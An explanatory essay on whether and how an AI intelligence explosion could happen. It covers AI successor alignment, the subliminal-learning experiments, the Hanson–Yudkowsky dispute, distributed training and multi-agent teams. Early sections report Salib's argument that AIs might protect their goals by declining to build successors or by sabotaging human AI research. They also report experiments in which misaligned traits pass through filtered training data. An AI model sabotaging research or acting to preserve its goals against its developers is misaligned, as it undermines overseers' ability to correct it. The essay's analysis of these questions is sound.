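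Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, imagines that an AI trained to make paper clips builds a better AI with the same goal. If each counts only the paper clips it makes itself, they compete for the same metal. Training both on a shared measure of success may not help, because an AI can learn a different goal from the one its training rewards. The first AI might come to value bending metal because that earned it rewards, while its successor discovers casting and comes to value that instead. The first AI would then consider its successor a failure, even though the successor does better by the shared measure.

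Researchers have observed this kind of mismatch, known as goal misgeneralisation. Salib describes an AI that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so it learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. A present-day AI would also have trouble checking a successor for such mistakes, since its learned goals are spread across billions of weights that nobody can fully interpret.

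Salib thinks that recognising the danger is easier than improving AI, and that improving AI is easier than making an improved AI share one's goals. He therefore predicted that progress would level off once AIs reached roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". It has not levelled off, and Claude models already do much of the work on later Claude models. But people decided to build those successors, and it is unclear whether current models have lasting goals to protect. The record so far is evidence that AI can help improve AI without the reluctance Salib describes, but it is not a fair test of his argument about more independent agents.

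*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. This doesn't mean the AI could keep its goals, but there are three reasons it might improve itself anyway.

The AI could change gradually, testing each version before making the next. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Salib objects that an AI whose values had drifted would want to keep the new values, not return to the old ones. To stop in time, the AI would have to predict the drift just before it happened, which might require interpreting its own weights. Keeping an unmodified earlier version in charge would partly meet this objection, though that version would have to judge work more advanced than its own.

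Competition could make it a bad choice for an AI to refuse to improve itself. Suppose an AI expects people to replace it within a year with a model that has only a 5% chance of sharing its goals. If it could build a successor with a 60% chance of sharing them, its goals would be more likely to survive if it did so. Competition would also favour AIs that did not care whether their goals survived. Salib replies that AIs may be better than people at avoiding an arms race, because they could show one another their code or predict the behaviour of exact copies, and there might be few of them at first. As he acknowledges, the AIs would have to understand one another's code, and people would keep building new AIs. He suggests that the existing AIs might then sabotage human research, so an AI's refusal to improve itself might not make it safe.

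Some improvements may leave an AI's goals unchanged. An AI could make exact copies of itself, move to faster chips or rewrite its scaffold without changing its weights. Salib objects that a copy may become a rival if the goal is for this particular AI to succeed, and he expects such goals to be common because training rewards an AI for what it does itself. He concedes that the rivalry disappears if both AIs value the total number of paper clips, whoever makes them. Even on his account, faster hardware is relatively safe, although he thinks a great increase in speed might change an AI's priorities. His argument is therefore stronger against new training and new architectures than against more copies and more chips.

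### Do traits pass from one model to the next?

Experiments on current models show some ways one model's traits can pass to another, though they cannot show whether a superintelligent agent's goals would survive a redesign. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through data that seems unrelated to it.

Researchers began with a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and instructed it to love owls. This "teacher" then continued lists of numbers. The researchers removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and used 10,000 of the remaining examples to train a "student", another copy of the same model without the instruction. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no special preference did not have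 this effect.

Harmful traits also transferred. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had it produce numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model.

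The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student, but not a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, apparently because both started from the same weights.

Cloud, Le and colleagues explained this with a theorem. If the teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small enough step of training on any of the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher, and will generally move it closer. The numbers can have this effect without containing a code for "owl", as long as they reflect how the teacher's weights have changed, because the student's weights are arranged in the same way.

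A smaller experiment separated the effect of starting weights from that of architecture. A student network was trained to imitate its teacher's outputs on images of random noise, using only outputs that did not stand for digits. It learned to recognise handwritten digits with more than 50% accuracy, although its training included no images of them. A student with the same architecture but different random starting weights did not learn the skill.

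Later work found that the effect is fragile and less dependent on shared weights than it first seemed. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to a few points in the data where teachers with different preferences would have produced different outputs. Leaving those points out of training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues picked examples from ordinary datasets so that the selection as a whole would favour a hidden trait, and found that the same selection could affect models with different architectures.

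These results suggest that if an AI improves itself by retraining the same weights, some of its traits could persist even if nobody meant to pass them on and a filter had removed every visible sign of them from the training data. A successor that started from new weights would probably lose many of those traits, including any that the old AI aimed to preserve. It could still learn whatever the training data expressed openly. For example, essays praising owls could teach almost any language model to like owls.

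A favourite animal is very different from a goal that an agent pursues over months and defends against interference. The teachers also had no plan to preserve anything, and the researchers chose the students. An AI that deliberately designed its successor could test, correct and retrain it. But to transfer a goal to new weights, the AI would have to express that goal in examples or tests, and it could do so only as accurately as it understood the goal.

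## Would the explosion happen in one system or across many?

An intelligence explosion would probably involve the AI systems of several companies, because companies have usually matched their rivals' advances in AI within months. That could change if AI made research much faster without making the results any easier to copy. A lead of a few months might then be enough for one company's AI to become far more capable than all the others.

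Part of the disagreement comes from the word "distributed", which can describe three different arrangements:

- One system runs on many machines. Yudkowsky usually pictures the exploding AI this way. It spreads onto more and more hardware but still pursues one set of goals.
- Many copies of an AI, or many AIs of much the same kind, work together. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses this case in *AGIs as collectives* (2020).
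- Many different systems improve one another, much as companies do when they buy each other's products. The economist Robin Hanson expects this in *Shared AI Wins* (2008). Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a version made up of specialised AI services.

An intelligence explosion inside a single company could still involve thousands of machines, millions of copies of an AI and dozens of specialised systems. How the AI is organised is therefore a separate question from whether its improvements reach anyone outside the company.

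### Do improvements leak to rivals?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky expected what he called FOOM, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* defines as a rapid and localised rise in an AI's intelligence through recursive self-improvement. By rapid he meant weeks or hours, though he added that his argument would also hold if the rise took two years.

Hanson also expected fast growth. In the same debate he guessed that an economy of machine minds would take between a week and a month to double. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects a doubling every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. He thinks the whole world economy would speed up together, because single innovations are usually tiny compared with it. The two men therefore disagree much more about who would share in the growth than about whether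 it would be fast.

In 2013, Yudkowsky asked why, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the leading country doesn't get further and further ahead of the next one. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what other countries had already worked out. Early humans, by contrast, moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees, which could not catch up because improvements in human genes never entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

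He then described two extreme forms that an explosion could take:

| | Improvements stay inside | Improvements spread |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to exchange parts | Similar enough to trade code and learned skills |
| Leading projects | Few and secretive | Very many, which publish or sell their results |
| Main source of an AI's improvement | Its own changes to itself | All the other AIs and researchers |
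| A rival slightly behind | Falls hopelessly behind | Catches up cheaply |
| Result | One AI able to restrain all the others | A lot of trade and no global coordination |

The conditions in a column need not occur together. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme mainly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be so large that the other conditions would hardly matter. In a case more extreme than he thought plausible, where a simple trick led to superintelligence in five seconds, rivals would be unlikely to find the trick in that time, and its owner would do better to use it than to sell it. Ord's work on generation times makes such a case even less plausible, since five seconds is not long enough to train a new model, let alone make a chip.

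Hanson's main objection is about scale. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, Hanson describes the scenario he doubts. One small team finds a set of innovations that makes its AI better than the entire rest of the world, other AIs included, at some mix of innovating and stealing, and the AI's resources then outgrow the world economy. In the 2008 debate, Hanson pointed out that there are roughly ten billion people, so an AI that started below one person's level would have to become about ten billion times more capable to outweigh them all.

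Hanson has also compared companies with countries. A company can do well by keeping one good product secret, but a country that stopped exchanging ideas with its neighbours would mostly hurt itself, because it depends on so many different innovations. He thinks a human-level AI would be more like a country, since it would need to be good at nearly everything.

This argument is strong against a few people with a secret program but weaker against a large AI company. Anthropic already has tens of thousands of agents at work, so it would not start from one machine below human level. An AI also would not have to outproduce everyone else to take control.

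The two men also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson said that if a two-year explosion became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

### Can AIs trade what they have learned?

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for a local explosion relied heavily on the variety of AI designs. Two AIs might each see an apple and form a concept of it, but their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. A developer would find it easier to train a new AI from scratch on the raw examples than to import another AI's concepts.

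Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few standard ones. Some early cars ran on steam, for example. Once developers share a standard, they can share improvements too, and those working alone on unusual designs rarely keep up. He also thought AI would need a vast amount of inherited human knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project to write common-sense facts into a database by hand, and said that expecting human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design was "pure fantasy".

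Each was partly right. AI designs have converged as Hanson expected, and nearly all leading language models are now variations on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Models did need to inherit a large part of human knowledge, but they got it by learning from enormous amounts of ordinary text, which is much closer to the approach Hanson dismissed than to Cyc.

Yudkowsky was right that learned concepts are hard to move between models. Nobody can simply take the concept of an apple out of one company's model and plug it into another's. But this barrier is weaker than he thought, because developers can train one model on another's answers, a method called distillation. The new model forms its own internal representations of the material, often at far lower cost than the first model did. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that many hidden traits would not carry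 over, but a rival developer mostly wants the skills that are visible in the answers.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved somewhat closer to Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and he no longer found an explosion shared across many systems completely unthinkable. He still expected people to be left out, since nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain.

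Later progress in AI did not settle the argument. Yudkowsky saw support for his view in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go and overtook earlier versions that had learned from human games. Hanson replied that one big advance is weak evidence of how often big advances happen, just as one big earthquake is weak evidence of the usual size of earthquakes. He suggested looking at citations, because if progress in AI came in unusually large jumps, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of them. He expected that they did not.

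### A loop with no self-improving agent

Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, rejects a different part of Yudkowsky's picture. Drexler thinks AI could improve recursively without any AI that improves itself. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI development consists of many tasks, such as finding useful methods, designing a system, preparing data, training and testing.
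2. If AI can do any given human task, it can eventually do all of these.
3. Better AI systems will do them better, which will produce still better AI systems.
4. None of the systems has to change itself, or to have any goal beyond finishing its own task.

Drexler argues that AI development might produce an agent that can transform itself, but does not need one. Putting every research skill inside one agent would, he thinks, make it harder to build and no more useful. He also thinks ordinary research would speed up first, because anyone with the technology for a self-improving agent could use it to automate their existing research, where they could test and replace each part separately.

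Drexler traces the common assumption that an advanced AI would be an individual to biology. An animal learns from its own experience, exists continuously and has to look after itself. Developers can instead train an AI on the pooled experience of many systems, start it when they need it, and replace it with a new version by copying a file. Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), described human minds as a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler adds that minds of any kind are a tiny cluster in the larger space of intelligent systems.

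As with the argument about radical redesign, we can infer little from the size of a space about which part of it people will reach. Drexler acknowledges that many people expect development to lead towards mind-like agents, whether or not anyone intends it, but replies that this need not happen from every starting point. He also says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents them.

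His account of the loop has held up well, since AI models already help build their successors without rewriting themselves. His emphasis on specialised systems has held up less well, because the "specialists" at AI companies are often one general model given different instructions.

Drexler also argues that a system of services need not behave like an expected-utility maximiser, which is a separate issue. Even if he is right about that and about the loop, Hanson could still be wrong, because one company could own every service, use them to automate all its research and share none of the results.

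### Collectives of similar AIs

Bostrom called a system of many smaller intellects a "collective superintelligence" if together they perform far better than any existing intelligent system across many very general fields. He contrasted it with an AI that thinks like a person but much faster, and with one whose thinking is of much higher quality. The members of a collective superintelligence need not be especially clever, and could even be people if there were enough of them and they were well enough organised.

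Ngo uses Bostrom's word "collective" for a narrower idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI with roughly human ability across most mental tasks. A collective AGI is a group of such AIs that work together much as people do. Each member is intelligent enough to take on many roles, whereas one of Drexler's services might do only one job. The members also learn individually and cooperate because it benefits them, unlike the parts of a single neural network, which developers train together on one objective.

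A developer could get a collective by training many AIs together, or by training one and copying it. Even a developer who had never planned to build a collective would be tempted to make copies, since they can do more work and share what they discover. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. If this continued for ten years, and all of it went into running more copies, there could be ten billion copies for each AI running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

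Genewein and colleagues treat such collectives as one of four routes to superintelligence, which they loosely define as an AI more capable than a large human organisation. AIs might form a group agent, such as a fully automated company, with beliefs and goals different from those of its members. Someone could design it, or it could develop from a market where AIs buy and sell services. They also think central control would work better among AIs than among people. A human chief executive needs layers of managers, but an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee.

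Adding more copies does not necessarily make the whole more intelligent. Ngo thinks a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, which is close to Solomonoff's remark about two experts sharing one head. But a group's procedures are much easier to change than the inside of a brain. A group could try new ways of dividing work or settling arguments, keep the best ones, and use them to look for others. This would be a form of recursive self-improvement even if every member stayed the same.

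How far that could go is unclear. Genewein and colleagues say human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from their members' different skills, and it is an open question whether copies of one model can gain much from the latter. A collective could fit either side of the Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute, since all the copies might belong to one company, or many companies might have collectives that learn from one another.

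### Does human history show that intelligence is social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further than any of these writers, calling the idea of a single, enormous mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They argue that an explosion would grow out of billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

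Part of their case is historical. Among primates, they say, intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language then let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not know how the whole economy worked, but the accounting system helped to run it. Each of these "intelligence explosions" came from a new way of connecting minds, without any improvement in individual brains.

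The rest of their case concerns today's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In earlier work, Evans and Agüera y Arcas found that two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, often produced something like a conversation between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Encouraging this conversation improved accuracy on hard problems. The conversation also became more common when training rewarded a model only for correct answers, so nobody had to teach it. Evans and colleagues expect agents to do the same thing on a larger scale by splitting into copies, giving the copies separate parts of a problem, and recombining the results.

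The history is a good reason not to think of intelligence as something that only individuals have. Ngo similarly argues that humans became a threat to chimpanzees because millions of people built up a culture that made them far more capable together, not because of one brilliant human. But individual brains mattered too. Psychologists who raised chimpanzees in their homes could not teach them to talk, so living in human society was not enough. Ngo uses the difference between humans and chimpanzees to illustrate the power of culture, while Yudkowsky uses it to illustrate genetic improvements that did not spread. Because the comparison fits both views, it is poor evidence for choosing between them.

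History is also an unreliable guide to whether one system could get ahead alone, because people had few ways to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky notes that agriculture, science and computers all brought gains, but nobody could use them to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. Nor could anyone copy an expert. If people can gain intelligence quickly only by organising themselves better, every rapid gain will be social. An AI could use what it gains from its work to get more chips, a larger model or better training.

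The conversations inside reasoning models may even count against the conclusion, because in each case a single model supplied all the points of view. If one system can get some of the benefits of a society by arguing with itself, it needs other systems less. "Almost certainly" therefore seems much too strong. The weaker claim that an explosion would begin among many people and AIs is easier to accept, because AI research already works that way.

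Copying also makes it easier for AI advances to leak to rivals. A model's weights are a file, and a rival who stole it would get years of accumulated learning at once, whereas a chimpanzee could not steal human genes. In this respect, AI advances leak even more easily than knowledge does between countries, which usually have to train their own experts before they can use an imported idea.

### How quickly do advances spread now?

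Advances in AI have recently leaked to other developers even when the first developer kept quiet about its methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain in detail how it trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published its weights and a description of the training.

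Protein structure prediction is an especially good test because Yudkowsky used it as an example. In his fully shared scenario, nobody can solve 90% of the problem before somebody else can solve 88% of it. In fact, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of every other entrant in the field's main competition in November 2020, a large jump of the kind Yudkowsky would expect. But by the following July, a group at the University of Washington had published a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and DeepMind had released its own code.

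Older abilities spread further as they become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. Even if costs fell only fourfold a year, work that now takes $1 billion of compute would cost about $250,000 in six years. This is good evidence that others will eventually get what the leader has today, but not that they will catch up, because the leader will have improved further by then.

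As of late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and none is far ahead of the other two. But the leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models understates their lead. A company can use an unreleased model in its own research while rivals have no access even to its answers. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment to protect this kind of lead.

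The need for chips does more than secrecy to concentrate AI development in a few projects. A competitor can read about a training method or steal a model's weights, but it still needs enough chips to use them. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so the field is closer to Yudkowsky's local extreme than to his global one, which has "many, many" projects.

Whether a lead of some months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does after a fixed delay, and capability doubles at a steady rate. The leader is then ahead by this factor:

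lead = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Lead with a 7-day delay | Lead with a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.01 times | 1.4 times |
| Month | 1.2 times | 64 times |
| Week | 2 times | 67 million times |

A follower can tolerate being six months behind if capability doubles every year, but has no hope of keeping up if it doubles every week. This is a problem for Hanson, who guessed in 2008 that a machine economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. If AI capability grew as fast as that economy, advances would have to spread far more quickly than they do today for capability to stay widely shared.

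The delay before competitors catch up with a leader might well shrink. Researchers now spend much of this delay working out what a competitor has done and repeating it, and AI could speed this up for followers as much as it speeds up the leader's own work. Companies would also gain more by selling new abilities quickly, because customers would pay a great deal for them. The delay in getting more chips would be much harder to shorten.

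The most likely outcome therefore falls between Yudkowsky's two extremes. A few companies with enough chips would stay fairly close to one another by copying each other's work, publishing research and hiring each other's staff, while most of the world fell further behind. One could still pull away if its research suddenly accelerated and it kept the reason secret. Yudkowsky thought the two extremes might be balanced closely enough for policy to decide between them, for example by giving a careful project enough money, chips and good researchers to stay ahead of its less careful rivals.

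## What does a system gain and lose by spreading across machines?

A system that spreads across machines can do many things at once and keep going when some of the machines fail, but it is slower at any work where each step depends on the one before. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends mostly on how often the parts need to exchange results.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 system in which a lead agent plans the research and sends out several other agents to search the web at the same time. Parallel searching cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Each agent has its own instructions and context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, so the group can read far more than one agent could.

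Agents can also share what they learn very easily. Anthropic had one agent test a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, without having to repeat the testing.

### How far apart can the parts of one mind be?

A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If two parts of a system must exchange results at every step, the length of the cable limits how many steps they can take per second.

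| Distance | Delay one way | Most steps per second | Time for a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 metres (one building) | 1 microsecond | 1,000,000 | 1 second |
| 1,000 kilometres | 5 milliseconds | 200 | 83 minutes |
| 20,000 kilometres (the other side of the world) | 100 milliseconds | 10 | 28 hours |

Real networks are slower than this, because equipment along the way adds delays and cables rarely run straight.

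No engineering can remove the delay, but a system can avoid much of it by communicating less often. If each step takes a microsecond, and two sites on opposite sides of the world can each do 1,000 steps between exchanges, the million steps take under two minutes.

A language model's train of thought is hard to divide in this way because the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. If the first half of the model's layers (its successive stages of calculation) were on one side of the world and the second half on the other, every token would need a round trip of 200 milliseconds before the next could begin. The model could then write at most five tokens a second, however fast its chips were. It could still work on thousands of separate problems at once, so distance limits the speed of each train of thought much more than the total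 amount of thinking.

Testing rival hypotheses, searching different archives and checking separate cases of a proof all work well when divided among distant machines, because each piece takes a long time and needs little from the others. Conversation also works well at a distance, because an agent that writes 100 tokens a second takes five seconds to write a 500-token message, and delivery adds only a tenth of a second.

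### Training one model at several sites

Developers normally train a large model in one data centre because the chips have to exchange data at every step. Each group of chips calculates how its share of the training data should change the weights. The groups then average their changes before any group starts the next step.

The amount of data is a problem as well as the delay. For a model with 12 billion 16-bit weights, one set of changes is 192 billion bits. A connection that carries 5 billion bits per second would take 38 seconds to send it, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

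DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces the traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. Each site then sends only the change in its weights over that period, and all the sites receive a combined update. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of after every step cuts the traffic a hundredfold.

The copies of the model on different machines drift apart between synchronisations, so waiting too long to synchronise makes the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports experiments on training over ordinary internet connections, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With DiLoCo, perplexity was 18.65 when the machines synchronised every 100 steps, 22.67 at every 500 and 28.17 at every 1,000. However, synchronising less often kept the machines busier.

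In the original method, every site also had to wait for the slowest. A Google team removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each site trains continuously, and a central program merges the work of those that are ready once there are enough of them. When a site that broke down returns, it picks up the changes it missed.

This matters because failures are routine in very large systems. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system with 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. The team simulated such a system and found that its chips would spend 40% of their time on useful work if they trained as one group, but 86% if they trained as 16 groups. Models trained by the new method did about as well on tests as models trained in the usual way. The real training runs used thousands of chips, so the results for millions come only from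 simulated failures.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method was also used to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The connections carried only 2 to 5 billion bits per second, and the model matched the quality of training at a single site while using 236 times less bandwidth. The result is encouraging, but the leading models are probably much larger, so it doesn't settle whether they could be trained the same way.

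Small errors in transmission can also build up. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 let the link carry three times as many updates. With 4 bits, the loss (a measure of the model's error) was only 1.8% higher after 40 rounds but 86% higher after 640, because the central copy and the copies at the sites had drifted apart. The problem disappeared when the central computer applied the same rounded update that it sent to the sites. The simulated network had only 22,000 weights, so a large language model may need quite a different number of bits.

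A developer can train a model across several sites and then run it in one building, because each site holds a full copy of the model throughout training.

### Do teams of agents do better than one?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated as equals. Hybrid teams had a leader and some direct discussion between members. The study tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Every team had the same tools and total computation budget as the single agent.

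The table gives a single agent's average success rate and how much higher or lower the best and worst kinds of team scored.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
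| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did about as well as single agents (0.3% worse). The large differences came from how well each task could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another study official filings and a third look at the company's operations, while the leader combined their findings. To make an item in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both jobs took almost no effort, and this left less of its budget for the actual work.

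Because they had to coordinate, the teams took between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent. By the study's measure of overlap, their members duplicated 41% to 50% of the work. Coordination is difficult partly because team members have to fit what they know into short messages, whereas a single agent can see everything it has done so far.

The study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not increases in wrong answers. The teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. Having a leader or other members check the work still seems valuable, since independent teams had no such checks and had the lowest overall success rate.

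Kim, Gu and colleagues also suggest as a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible, because a good agent leaves less room for improvement. But office tasks are an exception in their data, and six sets of tasks are too few to establish a threshold.

Anthropic's results look much better for teams. On its internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 models led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one thing at a time and failed.

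However, Anthropic's teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while its single agents used about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. When Anthropic analysed results on a different test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit of a team may come from using more tokens, which a team makes convenient.

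The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Teams often use a fixed amount of computation badly, but they can use more computation than one agent could use well. Anthropic's comparison may be more relevant to an AI company with plenty of chips and an urgent problem. But Anthropic warned that teams suited most programming less well than research, because the parts of a program depend more on one another.

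### How large can a team become?

If every agent in a team may need to talk to every other, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. The hierarchy that Good expected among linked machines would avoid most of these connections. With one manager for every ten agents or managers at the level below, 1,000 agents need 111 managers and only 1,110 links. But a message between distant branches has to pass through five managers, and each may leave something out.

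In a note to his 1962 chapter, Good also suggested that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might face "insuperable problems of organisation" and become mentally unbalanced, just as companies and countries can be too big. He thought this might explain why people are not more intelligent and why genius seems related to madness, but he found other explanations more convincing. Geniuses and madmen had often been mistreated in childhood, he wrote, and a larger head might make people top-heavy. Head size would not limit an AI, so the size of the human brain is little evidence of how large a well-organised artificial one could be.

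In experiments, teams of agents have stopped improving at fairly small sizes. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried up to nine agents. Teams built from one of the weaker models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven, and decentralised teams built from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. They predict from their data that a team of ten would need about 157 turns for a task that takes a single agent about seven. The average budget in the study was only 4,800 tokens, so each turn would get about 30 tokens, or roughly one sentence. The best team size might be much larger with a larger budget.

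*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in app development. Its title refers to a book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. As the team grew, the number of tokens used per agent fell at first, reached its lowest point at about eight agents, and then rose as the agents had to coordinate more. This figure measures token use, so it doesn't show that eight agents write the best apps or finish soonest.

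Most of the 30,000 or so agents inside Anthropic can work on separate tasks, so they do not all have to discuss one problem. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about very large workforces, although they are evidence against very large discussions.

### Debates inside a single model

Evans and colleagues based part of their case for a social intelligence explosion on the conversations inside reasoning models. The evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), who had another AI model label the reasoning written for 8,262 problems. The reasoning models wrote conversationally more often than comparable ordinary models, even when the texts were equally long. This is only a correlation, and a model that reasons well might just happen to write that way.

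To test causation, the researchers changed the internal activity of a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that breaks this activity into 32,768 features and chose one that is active when someone in a conversation expresses surprise or realisation, as in "Oh!". Strengthening this feature while the model solved number puzzles, such as using 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

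This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that debate does. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its answers much more often, so an "Oh!" might help simply by prompting a check. Other randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than non-conversational ones. Suppressing the feature also did little harm, which counts slightly against the theory.

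In another experiment, before a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, was trained with rewards for correct answers, one version studied solutions written as dialogues and another studied solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version solved about 38% of puzzles and the monologue version 28%. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the dialogue version scored 40% and the monologue version 18% after 150 steps. A Qwen model with no preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version, and became more conversational as it trained. Dialogue therefore seems to help small models learn to reason on simple tasks, but it is still unclear whether it matters as much for the largest models.

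These internal debates avoid the main drawback that Kim, Gu and colleagues found in teams. Every "voice" can see everything the others have written, so none has to summarise its work for the rest. But all the voices come from one set of weights, so they may share the same blind spots.

### Parts trained together, and insights that come in order

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo expects one double-sized brain to outdo two ordinary ones because its parts fit together better. Training adjusts all the parts of a neural network together, so they can develop specialised ways of communicating. Members of a group who learned separately need a common language, which usually carries less information.

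Training a group as a whole is also harder. If one agent starts learning a new skill, it may disrupt the others at first. The group's reward then falls, and the agent learns to stop trying.

The experiments mostly support Ngo on tasks whose parts all depend on each other. They are not quite a fair test, because most of the agents were general models not trained to work as a team. Training them together might reduce the duplication and the misunderstandings. The agents could also exchange internal signals directly instead of writing messages, as Ngo suggests and as Kim, Gu and colleagues do too. A group that did this would gradually become more like one large network.

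Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, makes a different argument against large groups. Liang thinks that new insights come in series, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the last. The argument uses Amdahl's law, which puts the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described into a formula:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the work that has to happen in order and N is the number of agents. If s is 10%, ten agents make the work 5.3 times faster and 100 agents make it 9.2 times faster, which is close to the tenfold limit. Faster thinking has no such limit, so an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could produce a year's worth of insights in less than four days.

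Liang also calculates the best size for a team of people who each have AI assistants. In one example, the best size falls from 100 people to 18 when AI makes each person ten times as productive, because everyone produces more work for the others to absorb. The numbers are illustrative, and the model mainly describes human effort, so it is only loosely relevant to groups made up entirely of AIs.

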